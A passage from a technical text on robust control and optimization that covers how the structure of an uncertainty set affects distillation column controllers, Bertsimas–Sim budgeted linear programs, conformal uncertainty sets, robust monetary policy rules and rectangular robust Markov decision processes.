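The location of an error of a given size can matter as much as its shape. When Skogestad and colleagues moved the error from the flows to the compositions, the score of the inverse-based controller for reflux and boilup fell from 5.78 to 0.96.

The order of multiplication explains the difference. Let G be the plant, Δ the error and kG⁻¹ the inverse-based controller, where k is an ordinary single-loop controller. With the error at the output, the whole loop is

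(I + Δ)G × kG⁻¹ = k(I + Δ),

because G and its inverse are next to each other and cancel. With the error at the input, the loop is

G(I + Δ) × kG⁻¹ = k(I + GΔG⁻¹).

Δ is now between G and its inverse. With 20% errors in opposite directions, the entries of GΔG⁻¹ range in size from 11.1 to 17.2. In a loop with one input and one output, G is a single number and cancels wherever the error enters.

Describing valve errors as composition errors would therefore lead an engineer to accept a controller that fails on the real column. Enlarging the set would not be practical. GΔG⁻¹ has size 28 in this example, so an unstructured set of output errors would need a radius of about 2,800% instead of 20% to include it. Such a set would also contain errors that cancel the plant's response entirely, which no controller could handle.

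An output error can be modelled as (I + Δ)G or, if the error is in the plant's time constant, as (I + Δ)⁻¹G. The two forms look similar but restrict the controller differently. Skogestad and colleagues warn that (I + Δ)⁻¹G cannot represent unknown behaviour at high frequencies, and that (I + Δ)G cannot represent a plant that might change from stable to unstable.

### When several errors should become one

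Skogestad and colleagues nevertheless advise engineers to lump errors together whenever they can. One reason is that this simplifies the calculations. The other is that a model with many separate errors allows them all to be at their worst at once, which becomes very unlikely as their number grows and may be impossible if they are correlated.

Their example is the four gains in the column's equations. These vary greatly with operating conditions, but giving each its own independent error allows behavior that a real column does not show. The determinant of the gain matrix, 0.864 × 1.082 − 0.878 × 1.096, is a small difference between two nearly equal products, so independent errors of just 0.7% are enough to make it zero. The two compositions could then move only in a fixed proportion to each other, and no controller could hold both at arbitrary targets. Skogestad and colleagues called the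 independent description "hopelessly conservative".

They replaced the four errors with a single number d, which changes the gains to

top = (0.878 + d)L − (0.864 + d)V and bottom = (1.082 − d)L − (1.096 − d)V.

The terms in d cancel in the determinant, so the determinant does not depend on d. Adding a 35% gain error in this form to the valve errors raises the μ-optimal controller's score only from 1.06 to 1.24.

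Using a single number for the errors in the four gains removes combinations that cannot occur. Merging the two valve errors into a full block adds such combinations, including a leak from boilup to distillate flow. The effect of merging depends on whether the merged description preserves the links between the errors.

Skogestad and colleagues also tried a 35% error in the time constants, which raised the μ-optimal controller's score to 1.29. Because the gain and time-constant errors had such similar effects, the researchers suggested that an engineer might include just one of them to simplify the calculation. This suggestion is based on results for this column and would have to be checked again for another plant.

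Engineers can also lose information about a known link between parts of a plant by treating it as an error. *Robust Performance of Decentralized Control Systems by Independent Designs* (Skogestad and Morari, 1989) discusses designing each loop separately and treating the interactions between loops as unknown. A bound on the size of an interaction allows either sign, even when the engineer knows the sign, which makes the robustness tests harder to pass.

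Hovd and colleagues found a case where merging errors led to a better controller simply because the computer could handle the resulting problem. Their plant was four identical reactors in parallel, with independent errors at each input and output. Treating the errors as full blocks let them split the design into four smaller problems, three of them identical, and gave a controller with a μ of 0.93. They then tried to improve it using the true, independent structure, but the best μ the software reached was 0.96, even though it started from the first controller. The true structure only removes errors from the set, so the first controller's μ could not have exceeded 0.93 under it. Hovd and colleagues attributed the worse result to numerical inaccuracies in the larger problem.

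### How much depends on the simple model

Skogestad and colleagues deliberately used a crude model whose condition number is the same at every frequency. Its simplicity helped make it a common test of design methods, as described in *The specification and purpose of a controller design case study*. *LV-Control of a high-purity distillation column* (Skogestad and Morari, 1988), a more realistic study of the same kind of column, still found that valve errors ruled out a controller that inverts the steady-state gains.

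But inversion can work if the controller also accounts for how quickly the column responds. Liquid takes time to run down the trays, so a change in reflux reaches the bottom later than the top. This makes the plant much less ill-conditioned for fast changes. Gjøsæter and Foss, in *On the Use of Diagonal Control vs. Decoupling for Ill-Conditioned Processes*, included this delay and tuned each controller for the lowest μ. With reflux and boilup as inputs and independent errors, μ was 0.78 for the inverse-based controller, 0.80 for two single loops and 0.71 for a μ-optimal controller. Skogestad and Lundström likewise found that well-tuned single loops could come close to the best possible controller.

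Inversion lost its advantage when Gjøsæter and Foss allowed delays of up to six minutes instead of one. The controllers then had to act more slowly, at speeds where the column is more ill-conditioned. Even with a much weaker performance requirement, the inverse-based controller scored 1.12 and the single loops 1.0.

The score of 5.78 is therefore a poor guide to how a well-tuned inverse-based controller would perform on a column with flow delays. These later studies all adjusted reflux and boilup, so none repeated the comparison between 0.95 and 4.1 for distillate flow and boilup.

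## A linear program with many uncertain coefficients

A linear program maximizes or minimizes one weighted sum, such as the total value of a cargo, while keeping others, such as its total weight, within limits. A large program can have hundreds of uncertain coefficients. Skogestad and colleagues advised merging errors partly because many separate errors are very unlikely to reach their worst values together. In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2001) keep the errors separate but limit how many can reach their worst values at once.

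### Three sizes of reserve

Take a single constraint, a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b. For a cargo, aⱼ is the weight of item j, xⱼ is the number loaded and b is the weight limit. Suppose each coefficient can be off by up to âⱼ in either direction. An error in coefficient j can then use up at most yⱼ = âⱼ|xⱼ| of the limit. A robust plan keeps a reserve for these errors:

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + reserve ≤ b.

The size of the reserve depends on the uncertainty set:

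| Uncertainty set | Reserve |
|---|---|
| Every coefficient can be at its worst | y₁ + … + yₙ |
| Ellipsoid of radius Ω | Ω√(y₁² + … + yₙ²) |
| Budget of Γ coefficients | sum of the Γ largest yⱼ |

The first row is Allen Soyster's 1973 model. It gives the most protection, but its plan can be much worse than the nominal one.

In the late 1990s, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski and, independently, Laurent El Ghaoui and colleagues proposed using ellipsoids, which leave out the corners where all the errors are at their worst. Ellipsoids introduce a square root that makes the problem nonlinear. The problem is still convex but takes more computation to solve, especially if some quantities must be whole numbers.

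Bertsimas and Sim's *budget of uncertainty*, Γ, ranges from 0 to n. At 0 there is no reserve, and at n the reserve equals Soyster's. With Γ = 2.5, the reserve covers the two largest yⱼ and half of the third largest.

### Keeping the constraint linear

Which errors have the largest yⱼ depends on the plan x, which the solver has not yet found. There are more than 10²⁵ ways to pick 31 errors out of 100, too many to list.

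Bertsimas and Sim instead write the adversary's choice as a small linear program. The adversary picks a fraction zⱼ of each error, between 0 and 1, to maximize y₁z₁ + … + yₙzₙ, and the fractions can add up to at most Γ. By linear programming duality, this maximum equals the minimum of

Γp + q₁ + … + qₙ, where p + qⱼ ≥ yⱼ for every j and no variable is negative.

Suppose three errors can be as large as 5, 3 and 1, and Γ = 2, so the reserve should be 5 + 3 = 8. If p = 3, only the first error exceeds p, by 2, and the formula gives 2 × 3 + 2 = 8. If p = 4, it gives 2 × 4 + 1 = 9, which is more than necessary but still safe.

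The protected constraint is therefore

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + Γp + q₁ + … + qₙ ≤ b, with p + qⱼ ≥ âⱼ|xⱼ| for every j.

The solver chooses p and the qⱼ together with x. No allowed choice can make the reserve too small, so the solver does not need to find the minimum separately. Two linear inequalities can express each absolute value, which makes the whole problem linear. If the original problem requires whole numbers, ordinary integer-programming software can still solve it.

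### A hundred independent errors

Suppose a constraint has 100 uncertain coefficients and each error can tighten it by up to one unit. Soyster's model requires a margin of 100 units. If the errors are independent and each is equally likely to tighten or loosen the constraint by a full unit, the chance that all 100 tighten it is about one in 10³⁰. Usually most of the errors cancel, and the standard deviation of their total is only 10 units.

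Bertsimas and Sim prove that if the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the constraint fails with probability at most exp(−Γ²/(2n)), whatever their exact distribution. With n = 100, a budget of Γ = 31 lowers this bound to 0.8%, so the plan reserves 31 units instead of 100.

The proof shows where each assumption matters. Let S be the sum of the errors, each measured as a fraction of its maximum. For any positive number θ, Markov's inequality gives

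P(S ≥ Γ) ≤ E[exp(θS)] / exp(θΓ).

The errors are independent, so the expected value on the right is a product of n factors, one for each error. Each factor is at most exp(θ²/2) because the errors are symmetric. The bound is then exp(nθ²/2 − θΓ), and its minimum, at θ = Γ/n, is exp(−Γ²/2n). The full proof extends this to errors with unequal effects.

A sharper bound in the same paper reduces the budget needed for a 1% risk from 30.3 to 24.3. With more errors, the budget can fall further below full protection. A 1% risk requires full protection with only 5 errors, but a budget of 33.9 is enough for 200 errors and 105 is enough for 2,000.

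An ellipsoid with Ω = 3.1 has the same 0.8% bound and also reserves 31 units. The two sets differ when the errors have unequal effects. If only 31 of the 100 errors affect the constraint, by up to one unit each, the budget still reserves 31 units but the ellipsoid reserves about 17. If only one error affects it, the budget reserves 1 unit and the ellipsoid reserves 3.1, more than the error's largest possible effect. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's full model avoids this excess by combining the ellipsoid with the original intervals.

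A planner could instead limit the probability of failure directly, but this can be far slower. In the ten-asset portfolio problem from the first section, Bertsimas and colleagues needed about 5.2 hours to solve eight such versions exactly, but solved 600 robust versions in under ten minutes.

### Errors with a common cause

The 0.8% bound can fail badly if the errors are not independent. If one cause moves all 100 errors together, up or down with equal probability, the total is either +100 or −100, and a reserve of 31 fails half the time. If ten independent causes each move ten errors this way, the reserve fails whenever at least seven causes move their errors up, which has a probability of 17%.

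Asymmetric errors can be similarly harmful. If the errors are independent but each uses up 0.3 units of the reserve on average, their total averages 30, and a reserve of 31 is too small nearly half the time.

When coefficients share common causes, Bertsimas and Sim apply the budget Γ to the causes instead of the coefficients. The planner estimates how much each cause moves each coefficient and adds up that cause's effects on the constraint. The reserve then covers the Γ causes with the largest totals. With ten causes, a 1% risk requires a budget of 8.2, or a reserve of 82 units, while with a single cause the planner has to reserve all 100.

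Modelling the causes can also reduce the reserve. If a cause raises some coefficients and lowers others, its effects partly cancel, and separate intervals don't account for this. But the planner has to know the causes, whereas Soyster's reserve is safe however the errors are related, as long as the intervals are right.

### The knapsack and portfolio experiments

Bertsimas and Sim tested the budget on the problem of choosing the most valuable cargo from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit of 4,000. The items' nominal weights were between 20 and 29, and each item's actual weight could differ from its nominal weight by up to 10%.

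| Γ | Bound on the chance of overloading | Value of cargo | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none given | 5,592 | 0 |
| 2.8 | 45% | 5,585 | 0.13% |
| 14.1 | 18% | 5,557 | 0.63% |
| 25.5 | 4.2% | 5,531 | 1.09% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 59.4 | 0.0018% | 5,456 | 2.43% |
| Full protection | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

Accepting a risk of at most 0.57% cuts the loss in objective value from 5.5% to 1.54%. These risks are calculated bounds that depend on the weight errors being independent and symmetric. A scale that reads 5% low for every item would violate both assumptions.

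In the second experiment, Bertsimas and Sim divided an investment among 150 stocks. The expected returns ranged from about 15% for the safest stock to 20% for the riskiest, whose actual return could be 29 percentage points higher or lower. They simulated each portfolio 10,000 times, setting each stock's return to the top or bottom of its range with equal probability.

| Γ | Bound on the chance of missing the guaranteed return | Expected return | Lowest simulated return |
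|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 20.0% | −8.9% |
| 10 | 23% | 17.8% | 10.8% |
| 20 | 6.0% | 16.8% | 12.5% |
| 30 | 0.9% | 16.8% | 12.5% |
| 40 | 0.07% | 16.8% | 12.5% |
| 45 | 0.02% | 15.0% | 12.7% |

When the budget Γ is 0, all the money goes into the riskiest stock. As Γ rises to 17, the portfolio spreads over all 150 stocks. Between 17 and 41, the portfolio stays the same, and raising Γ only lowers the model's guaranteed return. Above 41, the solution switches to the safest stock alone, which is also Soyster's solution.

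This switch protects against all 150 stocks having their lowest possible returns at the same time. The diversified portfolio would then return about 1.4%, compared with 12.7% for the safest stock. Under the simulation's assumptions, the chance of all 150 doing so is about one in 10⁴⁵, and guarding against it lowers the expected return by 1.8 percentage points. But real stocks often fall together, and Bertsimas and Sim themselves use portfolios as an example of errors with common causes.

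The budget helped much less in a third test, on a standard linear program called PILOT4. The test allowed errors of up to 2% in coefficients that looked unnecessarily precise. Full protection worsened the objective by 7.1%, and accepting a 2.3% risk of violating a constraint reduced the loss only to 6.9%. No constraint had more than 29 uncertain coefficients, too few for the errors to cancel reliably.

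### Learning the set from data

The budget model assumes that the planner already knows the intervals, whereas *conformal prediction* uses past forecast errors to set the size of the uncertainty set. The planner chooses a score that measures how far an outcome is from its forecast, then calculates it for past cases not used to build the forecast. With 99 such cases and a coverage target of 90%, the set's radius is the 90th smallest score, and the set contains every outcome whose score is no higher than that.

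This works if the old and new cases are *exchangeable*, which means that their order carries no information. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it falls within the radius at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even if errors within a case are asymmetric or share a cause, but it can fail if conditions change between the old cases and the new one. It also holds only on average, so coverage may be lower for some kinds of case.

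The score determines the shape of the set. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026) gets a box by scoring the largest single error, an ellipsoid by scoring a distance that accounts for correlations, and a budget set by scoring the sum of the errors. This budget set does not cap each error separately. With the earlier costs of 5, 3 and 1 and a radius of 2, the adversary could put both units of error on the first coefficient, so the reserve would be 10 instead of 8.

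Zhao and colleagues compared the three shapes on data from the online grocer Dingdong Maicai, fixing a week of orders for each product and store in advance. The budget set had the lowest average cost at every target they tried, from 50% to 90%, and the box became increasingly conservative as the target rose. At 90%, the budget set cost 7.7% less than relying on the forecast alone. The test favoured caution, because they multiplied actual demand by random factors between 0.8 and 1.4, which raised it by 10% on average.

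*Learning Decision-Focused Uncertainty Sets in Robust Optimization* (Wang, Van Parys and Stellato, 2023) points out that requiring a set to cover most outcomes can be much stricter than necessary. In the example with 100 errors, suppose each error is always plus or minus one unit. The absolute errors then always add up to 100, so a budget set with Γ = 31 never contains the actual outcome, yet the constraint holds more than 99% of the time. A box, ellipsoid or budget set that contained 99% of the outcomes would have to reserve all 100 units. Judging the set only by the errors' total effect on the constraint would reduce the reserve to about 24 units.

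Wang and colleagues therefore drop the coverage requirement. They choose the set that leads to the best decisions in both average and bad cases, while limiting the average size of the worst constraint violations.

*Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* keeps the coverage requirement but fits the uncertainty set's shape to the decision. It uses one batch of data to find the polyhedron that gives the lowest average worst-case cost. It then sets the radius on a separate batch, because reusing the first tends to make the set too small.

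One test used data on the heating and cooling needs of buildings to decide how to divide a fixed budget between controlling heating and controlling cooling. Each run used 320 buildings to fit the forecast, 160 to learn a four-sided shape, 144 to set the radius and 144 for testing. The table shows averages over 80 random splits, with a coverage target of 90%. Regret is the extra cost compared with the best decision in hindsight.

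| Uncertainty set | Coverage | Area | Worst-case cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box from the largest error | 90.7% | 0.87 | 0.386 | 0.038 |
| Box with separately set sides | 91.0% | 0.81 | 0.279 | 0.047 |
| Circle | 90.5% | 0.88 | 0.339 | 0.076 |
| Polygon learned for small area | 90.6% | 0.77 | 0.409 | 0.071 |
| Polygon learned for the decision | 90.0% | 1.15 | 0.236 | 0.056 |

The polygon learned for the decision had a worst-case cost 39% lower than the first box, even though its area was larger. This can happen because neither set contains the other, and the polygon extends mostly in directions that do little harm to the decision. The worst-case cost varied considerably between splits, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 for both sets. Learning the shape and setting the radius took an average of 860 seconds per run, compared with less than 0.01 seconds for the box.

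The learned polygon had the better guarantee but led to worse decisions on the test buildings. Its regret was 0.056, compared with 0.038 for the first box, so a user who cared mainly about typical costs would have done better with the box.

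## An interest-rate rule built to resist arbitrary shocks

In the cargo problem, an error in an item's weight matters more when the planner loads more of that item, so the reserve grows with the amount loaded. Economists studying monetary policy have often used uncertainty sets that instead represent all of a model's errors as shocks whose total size has the same limit whatever the central bank does. Onatski and Williams show that a rule designed for such a set can be less safe than an ordinary one.

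### A small model of inflation and output

Their example uses a model of the US economy that Glenn Rudebusch and Lars Svensson estimated in 1999. Let π be inflation, i the central bank's interest rate, and y the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds its sustainable level. A bar marks an average over the latest four quarters. Then

πₜ₊₁ = 0.70πₜ − 0.10πₜ₋₁ + 0.28πₜ₋₂ + 0.12πₜ₋₃ + 0.14yₜ + shock

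yₜ₊₁ = 1.16yₜ − 0.25yₜ₋₁ − 0.10(īₜ − π̄ₜ) + shock.

The difference īₜ − π̄ₜ is the real interest rate. All variables are deviations from their averages, and the bank wants inflation and the output gap to be zero.

The four inflation coefficients add up to 1, so inflation does not return to its target by itself. If output stayed 1% above its sustainable level, inflation would rise by about 0.3 percentage points every year. To stop this, the bank has to raise the real interest rate, which lowers output and then inflation.

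The bank follows a rule of the form

iₜ = aπ̄ₜ₋₁ + byₜ₋₂,

with delays because the data arrive late. A higher a or b makes the rule more aggressive. The best-known rule of this type, which John Taylor proposed in 1993, has a = 1.5 and b = 0.5. The loss in each quarter is π̄ₜ² + yₜ² + ½(iₜ − iₜ₋₁)², so the bank also dislikes abrupt changes in the interest rate. Onatski and Williams admit that they chose the delays and the last term of the loss to sharpen their results.

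### Shocks with a fixed budget

The unstructured set allows an arbitrary error in each equation every quarter. The only restriction is that the squared errors, each divided by the normal variance of that equation's shocks, must add up to less than a budget η. This approach resembles the early work of Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who brought robust control into macroeconomics.

As η grows without limit, the robust policy becomes the H∞ control policy, which minimizes the worst-case gain from shocks to the quantities the bank cares about. For this model, the rule has a = 3.10 and b = 1.41. Onatski and Williams call it "extremely robust", with the quotation marks in the original.

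They then tested the rule against errors in the model's coefficients. They imagined a policymaker who suspects that the model leaves out some delayed effects, and re-estimated the model with an extra lag of output in both equations and an extra lag of the real interest rate in the second. The data do not determine the new coefficients exactly. A confidence ellipsoid contains the combinations of coefficients within a certain statistical distance of the estimates, and a lower percentage means a smaller ellipsoid. The policymaker wanted a rule that worked throughout the 50% ellipsoid.

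The robust rule fails inside the 20% ellipsoid. The table compares the model that it destabilizes with the other two.

| Coefficient | Original model | Estimates with extra lags | Destabilized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the latest real interest rate on output | −0.10 | −0.32 | −0.51 |
| Effect of the previous quarter's real rate | none | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Effect of the latest output gap on inflation | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
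| Effect of the previous quarter's output gap | none | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| Squared distance from the estimates with extra lags | 5.34 | 0 | 6.15 |

No coefficient in the destabilized model is more than about 1.6 standard errors from its estimate. The two interest-rate effects add up to roughly the same total in all three models, and so do the two output effects. The destabilized model differs mainly in timing, with effects that are stronger at first and then partly reverse. Statistically, it is almost as close to the re-estimated model as the original model the rule was designed for.

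A delayed version of the Taylor rule keeps the economy stable throughout at least the 60% ellipsoid, so the task was possible even though the robust rule failed at it.

### An error that grows with the policy

Suppose inflation settles one point above target. The Taylor rule raises the interest rate by 1.5 points, so the real rate rises by 0.5. The robust rule raises it by 3.1 points, so the real rate rises by 2.1. If the immediate effect of the real rate on output is −0.51 instead of −0.32, the forecast of next quarter's output is wrong by about 0.1 points under the Taylor rule and 0.4 under the robust rule. The bank then also reacts to the resulting output and inflation.

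A fixed budget of shocks does not capture this, because the adversary has the same budget whether the bank reacts mildly or strongly. The calculation therefore includes no penalty for relying heavily on an uncertain coefficient. If the feedback makes the economy unstable, the errors grow until they exceed any budget. The small-gain theorem guarantees that the robust rule can withstand feedback errors up to some size, but this limit does not depend on which coefficients the data leave uncertain.

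A guarantee over the set of arbitrary shocks implies nothing about the ellipsoid of ten uncertain coefficients, because the set of shocks doesn't contain the destabilized model. This is true even though the set of shocks looks broader, since the shocks can follow any pattern over time.

### Aggressive policy from a broad set

The unstructured set also made policy more aggressive, although people often expect uncertainty to make a central bank cautious. William Brainard gave the classic argument for caution in 1967. Suppose a bank wants to lower output by 1 point, and a unit of policy lowers it by 1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5. To minimize the expected squared miss, the bank should use 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8 units, because a larger move makes the result less certain.

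This reason for caution disappears with arbitrary shocks, because the bank knows exactly what its interest rate does. The worst shocks push inflation persistently in one direction, and a strong response is the best protection against them.

Tetlow and von zur Muehlen (2000), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Misspecified Models*, examined whether uncertainty could explain why central banks react less strongly than optimal rules recommend. They used a model in which people anticipate future policy. The less structure they imposed on the uncertainty, the more aggressive the robust rule tended to be. When they allowed errors only in the lags, the rule became much milder and very similar to the rule they had estimated from actual US policy. They did not think this was enough evidence that the Federal Reserve had been following a robust policy.

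Structured uncertainty does not always lead to milder policy, however. One-time shifts in parameters also produced aggressive rules in their model. *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, which uses the Rudebusch–Svensson equations, finds that robust policies are more aggressive in most but not all cases, and that the result depends strongly on how the uncertainty is described. Other economists have found that uncertainty about how long inflation persists calls for a stronger response. Whether robust policy is milder or more aggressive depends on whether the adversary can exploit the bank's actions or its inaction.

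An aggressive rule also needs room to cut interest rates. Levine and Pearlman (2007), in *Robust Monetary Rules under Unstructured and Structured Model Uncertainty*, studied a model in which the optimal policy without model uncertainty would take the interest rate to zero in about 26% of quarters. Adding arbitrary shocks made the rate even more volatile. To keep the chance of reaching zero at 2.5%, the bank had to accept average inflation of 0.66% a quarter, compared with 0.08% without a concern for robustness. For a bank that could commit to its future policy, this raised the worst-case cost of robustness from the equivalent of 0.014% of consumption to 0.24%.

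Another rule was designed for four versions of the model that differed only in how often firms change their prices. This rule did not call for unusually aggressive policy. But it minimized the average loss over the four versions instead of the worst loss, and only one parameter varied, so comparing it with the rule built to resist arbitrary shocks does not isolate the effect of structuring the uncertainty.

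### Estimating the errors

Onatski and Williams next built an uncertainty set from the model's past mistakes. They estimated how the errors in each equation depended on earlier inflation, output and interest rates, and how long shocks persisted. They also included errors in the figures the bank had at the time, since statisticians later revise them. They described all these errors with eleven unknown functions and used a simulation to draw thousands of plausible versions of those functions.

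One kind of robust rule minimizes the average loss over these draws. The other minimizes the worst loss over a set that lets each function vary separately at every frequency. For each function and frequency, the set is a circle in the complex plane that contains half of the draws.

This set specifies where the errors enter but leaves out the correlations between them. Its worst-case model fell far outside the range covering the middle half of the simulated models.

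With little prior information, the set was too large to be useful, because every rule they tried could leave the economy unstable. They then added the prior assumption that most plausible models would be stable under the Taylor rule, which shrank the set considerably. The table shows the best rules under this assumption. Their coefficients are not directly comparable with 3.10 and 1.41, because the bank now responds to the latest available data and the loss depends on the level of the interest rate instead of its change.

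| What the rule minimizes | Errors allowed | Response to inflation | Response to output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in the original model | none | 2.10 | 1.20 | 27.4 |
| Average loss | all frequencies | 2.73 | 1.18 | 29.6 |
| Average loss | business-cycle frequencies | 2.64 | 1.08 | 26.3 |
| Worst-case loss | all frequencies | 2.00 | 1.00 | 79.1 |
| Worst-case loss | business-cycle frequencies | 1.50 | 0.50 | 27.9 |

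When errors can occur at all frequencies, the worst-case rule is almost the same as the best rule without errors. The comparison of worst-case rules used steps of 0.25, which are too coarse to distinguish the two. Choosing the robust rule therefore adds almost no loss in the original model, even though the worst-case loss is almost three times the loss in that model.

Separate analyses of each source of error confirmed that uncertain shocks and uncertain coefficients are different problems. Allowing shocks to persist in unknown ways raised the worst-case loss by 65% but hardly changed the best rule. Without the stabilizing assumption, errors in the coefficients and lags could destabilize the economy under any rule. Yet most of these errors, when simulated, made the economy easier to control, so the rule that minimized average loss became milder, with responses of 1.44 and 0.55.

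### Leaving out slow-moving errors

The largest worst-case losses came from errors at very low frequencies, which represent slow drifts in inflation and output. Onatski and Williams doubted that their model was very informative about these drifts, because it describes short-run fluctuations and they had removed the long-run averages from the data before estimating it.

The circles also fit poorly at low frequencies, where the values of the simulated functions lay close to the real axis. A circle around them includes values with large imaginary parts, which none of the draws had. The scaled bound on μ is conservative for the same reason when it treats a real parameter as complex.

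They therefore repeated the calculation with errors only in cycles of 6 to 32 quarters. The worst-case rule then had responses of 1.5 and 0.5, exactly those of the Taylor rule. An aggressive rule suppresses slow drifts but worsens fluctuations over the business cycle, so it was no longer worthwhile once the adversary could not cause drifts.

The worst-case loss of 27.9 covers fewer errors than the earlier 79.1, so the fall does not measure an improvement in policy. If inflation can drift for reasons the model omits, the milder rule has no guarantee against it. The decision to exclude low frequencies rested partly on a judgment about what monetary policy is for. Dück and Verona, in *Robust frequency-based monetary policy rules*, likewise found that central banks should respond less strongly to inflation if they aim to stabilize the economy at particular frequencies. They looked for rules that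 work across a large set of models, and uncertainty about the model called for further caution.

### A family of models with a protective belt

Hansen and Sargent later changed their approach. In *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (2022), they explain that their earlier work started from one baseline model and "lumped" specific alternatives together with a vast number of others that were statistically close to it. The new approach starts from a family Q of *structured models*, each with a scientific or economic rationale. For example, the models could share the same equations but have different coefficients. *Unstructured models* surround this family. They have no rationale of their own but would be hard to distinguish statistically from a member of the family.

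They measure closeness by *relative entropy*, R(p‖q), the average under p of the logarithm of p's probability divided by q's. It is zero when the models are identical. In a simple version for a single decision, the value of a policy is

min over all p of [ expected payoff under p + λ × min over q in Q of R(p‖q) ].

The adversary can choose any model p but incurs a penalty that depends on p's distance from the nearest structured model. A lower λ reduces the penalty on distant models, so it represents a greater fear that all the structured models are wrong.

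Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, call the unstructured models a "protective belt". There is no need to search through them one by one. For each structured model q, the adversary's best choice gives

−λ log( expected value under q of exp(−payoff/λ) ),

and the value of the policy is the lowest of these results over Q.

Suppose a policy pays 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, while the alternative always pays 6. The chance of failure is 20% under one structured model and 30% under another. If the decision-maker trusts this family of models completely, the risky policy is the better choice because its worst expected payoff is 7. With λ = 20 its value falls to 6.44, which is still above 6. With λ = 10 it falls to 5.84, and the decision-maker chooses the safe alternative.

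The decision-maker can judge whether λ = 10 is sensible by looking at the model that the adversary picks, which raises the chance of failure from 30% to 54%. If past records make 54% absurd, λ is too low. Hansen and Sargent recommend this kind of check, following the statistician Irving Good, who argued in 1952 that a worst-case solution is reasonable only if the worst case is itself reasonable. They also prove that the guarantee covers every model at least as close to the family as the adversary's model.

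In the interest-rate example, the family could consist of the models in the 50% ellipsoid. The adversary could then choose, without penalty, the model that the aggressive rule destabilizes. The rule's expected loss would be infinite, so the bank would reject it. The belt would also protect against errors that no change in the ten coefficients can describe.

For decisions over time, Hansen and Sargent use a penalty instead of a larger set because the larger set would make decisions far too cautious. Planning step by step with a worst-case set usually requires the set to be rectangular, and expanding a relative-entropy set until it is rectangular adds too many implausible models.

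Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the formula from principles about how a cautious person should choose. One policy clearly beats another if it does better around every structured model, after allowing for errors in each. When neither policy clearly beats the other, the person prefers a certain payoff to an uncertain one. They show that if the person trusts the structured models completely, the formula reduces to the ordinary worst case over Q. If there is only one model and the person fully trusts it, the formula reduces to the expected payoff under that model.

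They also describe less extreme versions that average over the structured models instead of using only the worst one. Each weight is the probability that its model is the best approximation in the family, rather than the probability that it is true, because the decision-maker suspects that none of the models is true. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent similarly separate doubts about these weights from doubts about the models, so that a decision-maker can guard against each to a different degree.

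The belt does not protect against an event that every structured model rules out, however low λ is, because relative entropy is infinite when p gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under q. In the example of the two roads, the belt would provide no protection against a second storm if every model in the family assumed that one could never happen.

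## Decision processes in which every state can go wrong at once

Hansen and Sargent avoided rectangular sets, but researchers in operations research and reinforcement learning often accept them because most alternatives are much harder to compute with. Accepting them means planning against an adversary who can make every part of the model wrong at once.

### The Bellman equation

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) describes a series of decisions with uncertain results. At each step the system is in some state s, such as the number of items a shop has in stock. The decision-maker picks an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The system then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. The usual goal is to maximize the expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is below 1.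 Reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy by trial and error, builds on the same model.

Let V(s) be the highest expected total that any policy can reach from state s. Then

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

This is the *Bellman equation*. A computer can start from any guess for V and repeatedly replace it with the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so with γ = 0.9, 100 rounds reduce it to less than 0.003% of its original size. This kind of calculation is called *dynamic programming*.

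The probabilities usually come from limited data. In a *robust MDP*, the decision-maker knows only that the probabilities lie in an uncertainty set U and looks for the robust policy.

### Independent errors in every state

A set is *state-action rectangular* if it consists of a separate set U(s, a) for each state and action, and the adversary's choice from one of these sets does not restrict its choice from any other. Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, describe how the adversary's choice then fits directly into the Bellman equation:

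V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × min over P in U(s, a) of the sum over s′ of P(s′) V(s′) ].

This works because the adversary can make one state worse without making another better, and doing so can only lower the values of the states that lead to it. The worst choice for each state and action is therefore part of the worst choice overall. The same repeated calculation converges to the answer, with one small minimization per state and action in each round.

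A *state-rectangular* set is a little more general because it can link the errors of different actions in the same state, but errors in different states are still independent. Ou and Bi (2024) explain in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that the adversary sees the action before choosing the probabilities if the set is state-action rectangular, but has to choose first if the set is only state-rectangular. In the second case, the decision-maker can gain by randomizing.

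*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with two actions in the starting state. The first leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad one otherwise, and the second does the reverse, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. Choosing between the actions by coin toss reaches the good state half the time whatever p is, which guarantees a total of about 2.4 when γ = 0.9. A state-rectangular set can preserve this guarantee because it can require both actions to use the same p. A state-action rectangular set lets the adversary use p = 0 for the first action and p = 1 for the second, so both lead to the bad state and the guarantee is zero.

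Neither kind of set can link errors in different states. If each of 100 states independently has a 2% chance of deviating from the nominal model, the chance that all of them deviate is about one in 10¹⁷⁰. A rectangular set still lets the adversary pick the worst model in every state at once.

### A radius that makes the probabilities irrelevant

A rectangular set can also be too large within each state. A common choice for U(s, a) is a ball of distributions whose *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the nominal one is below some radius. This divergence is the relative entropy that Hansen and Sargent used.

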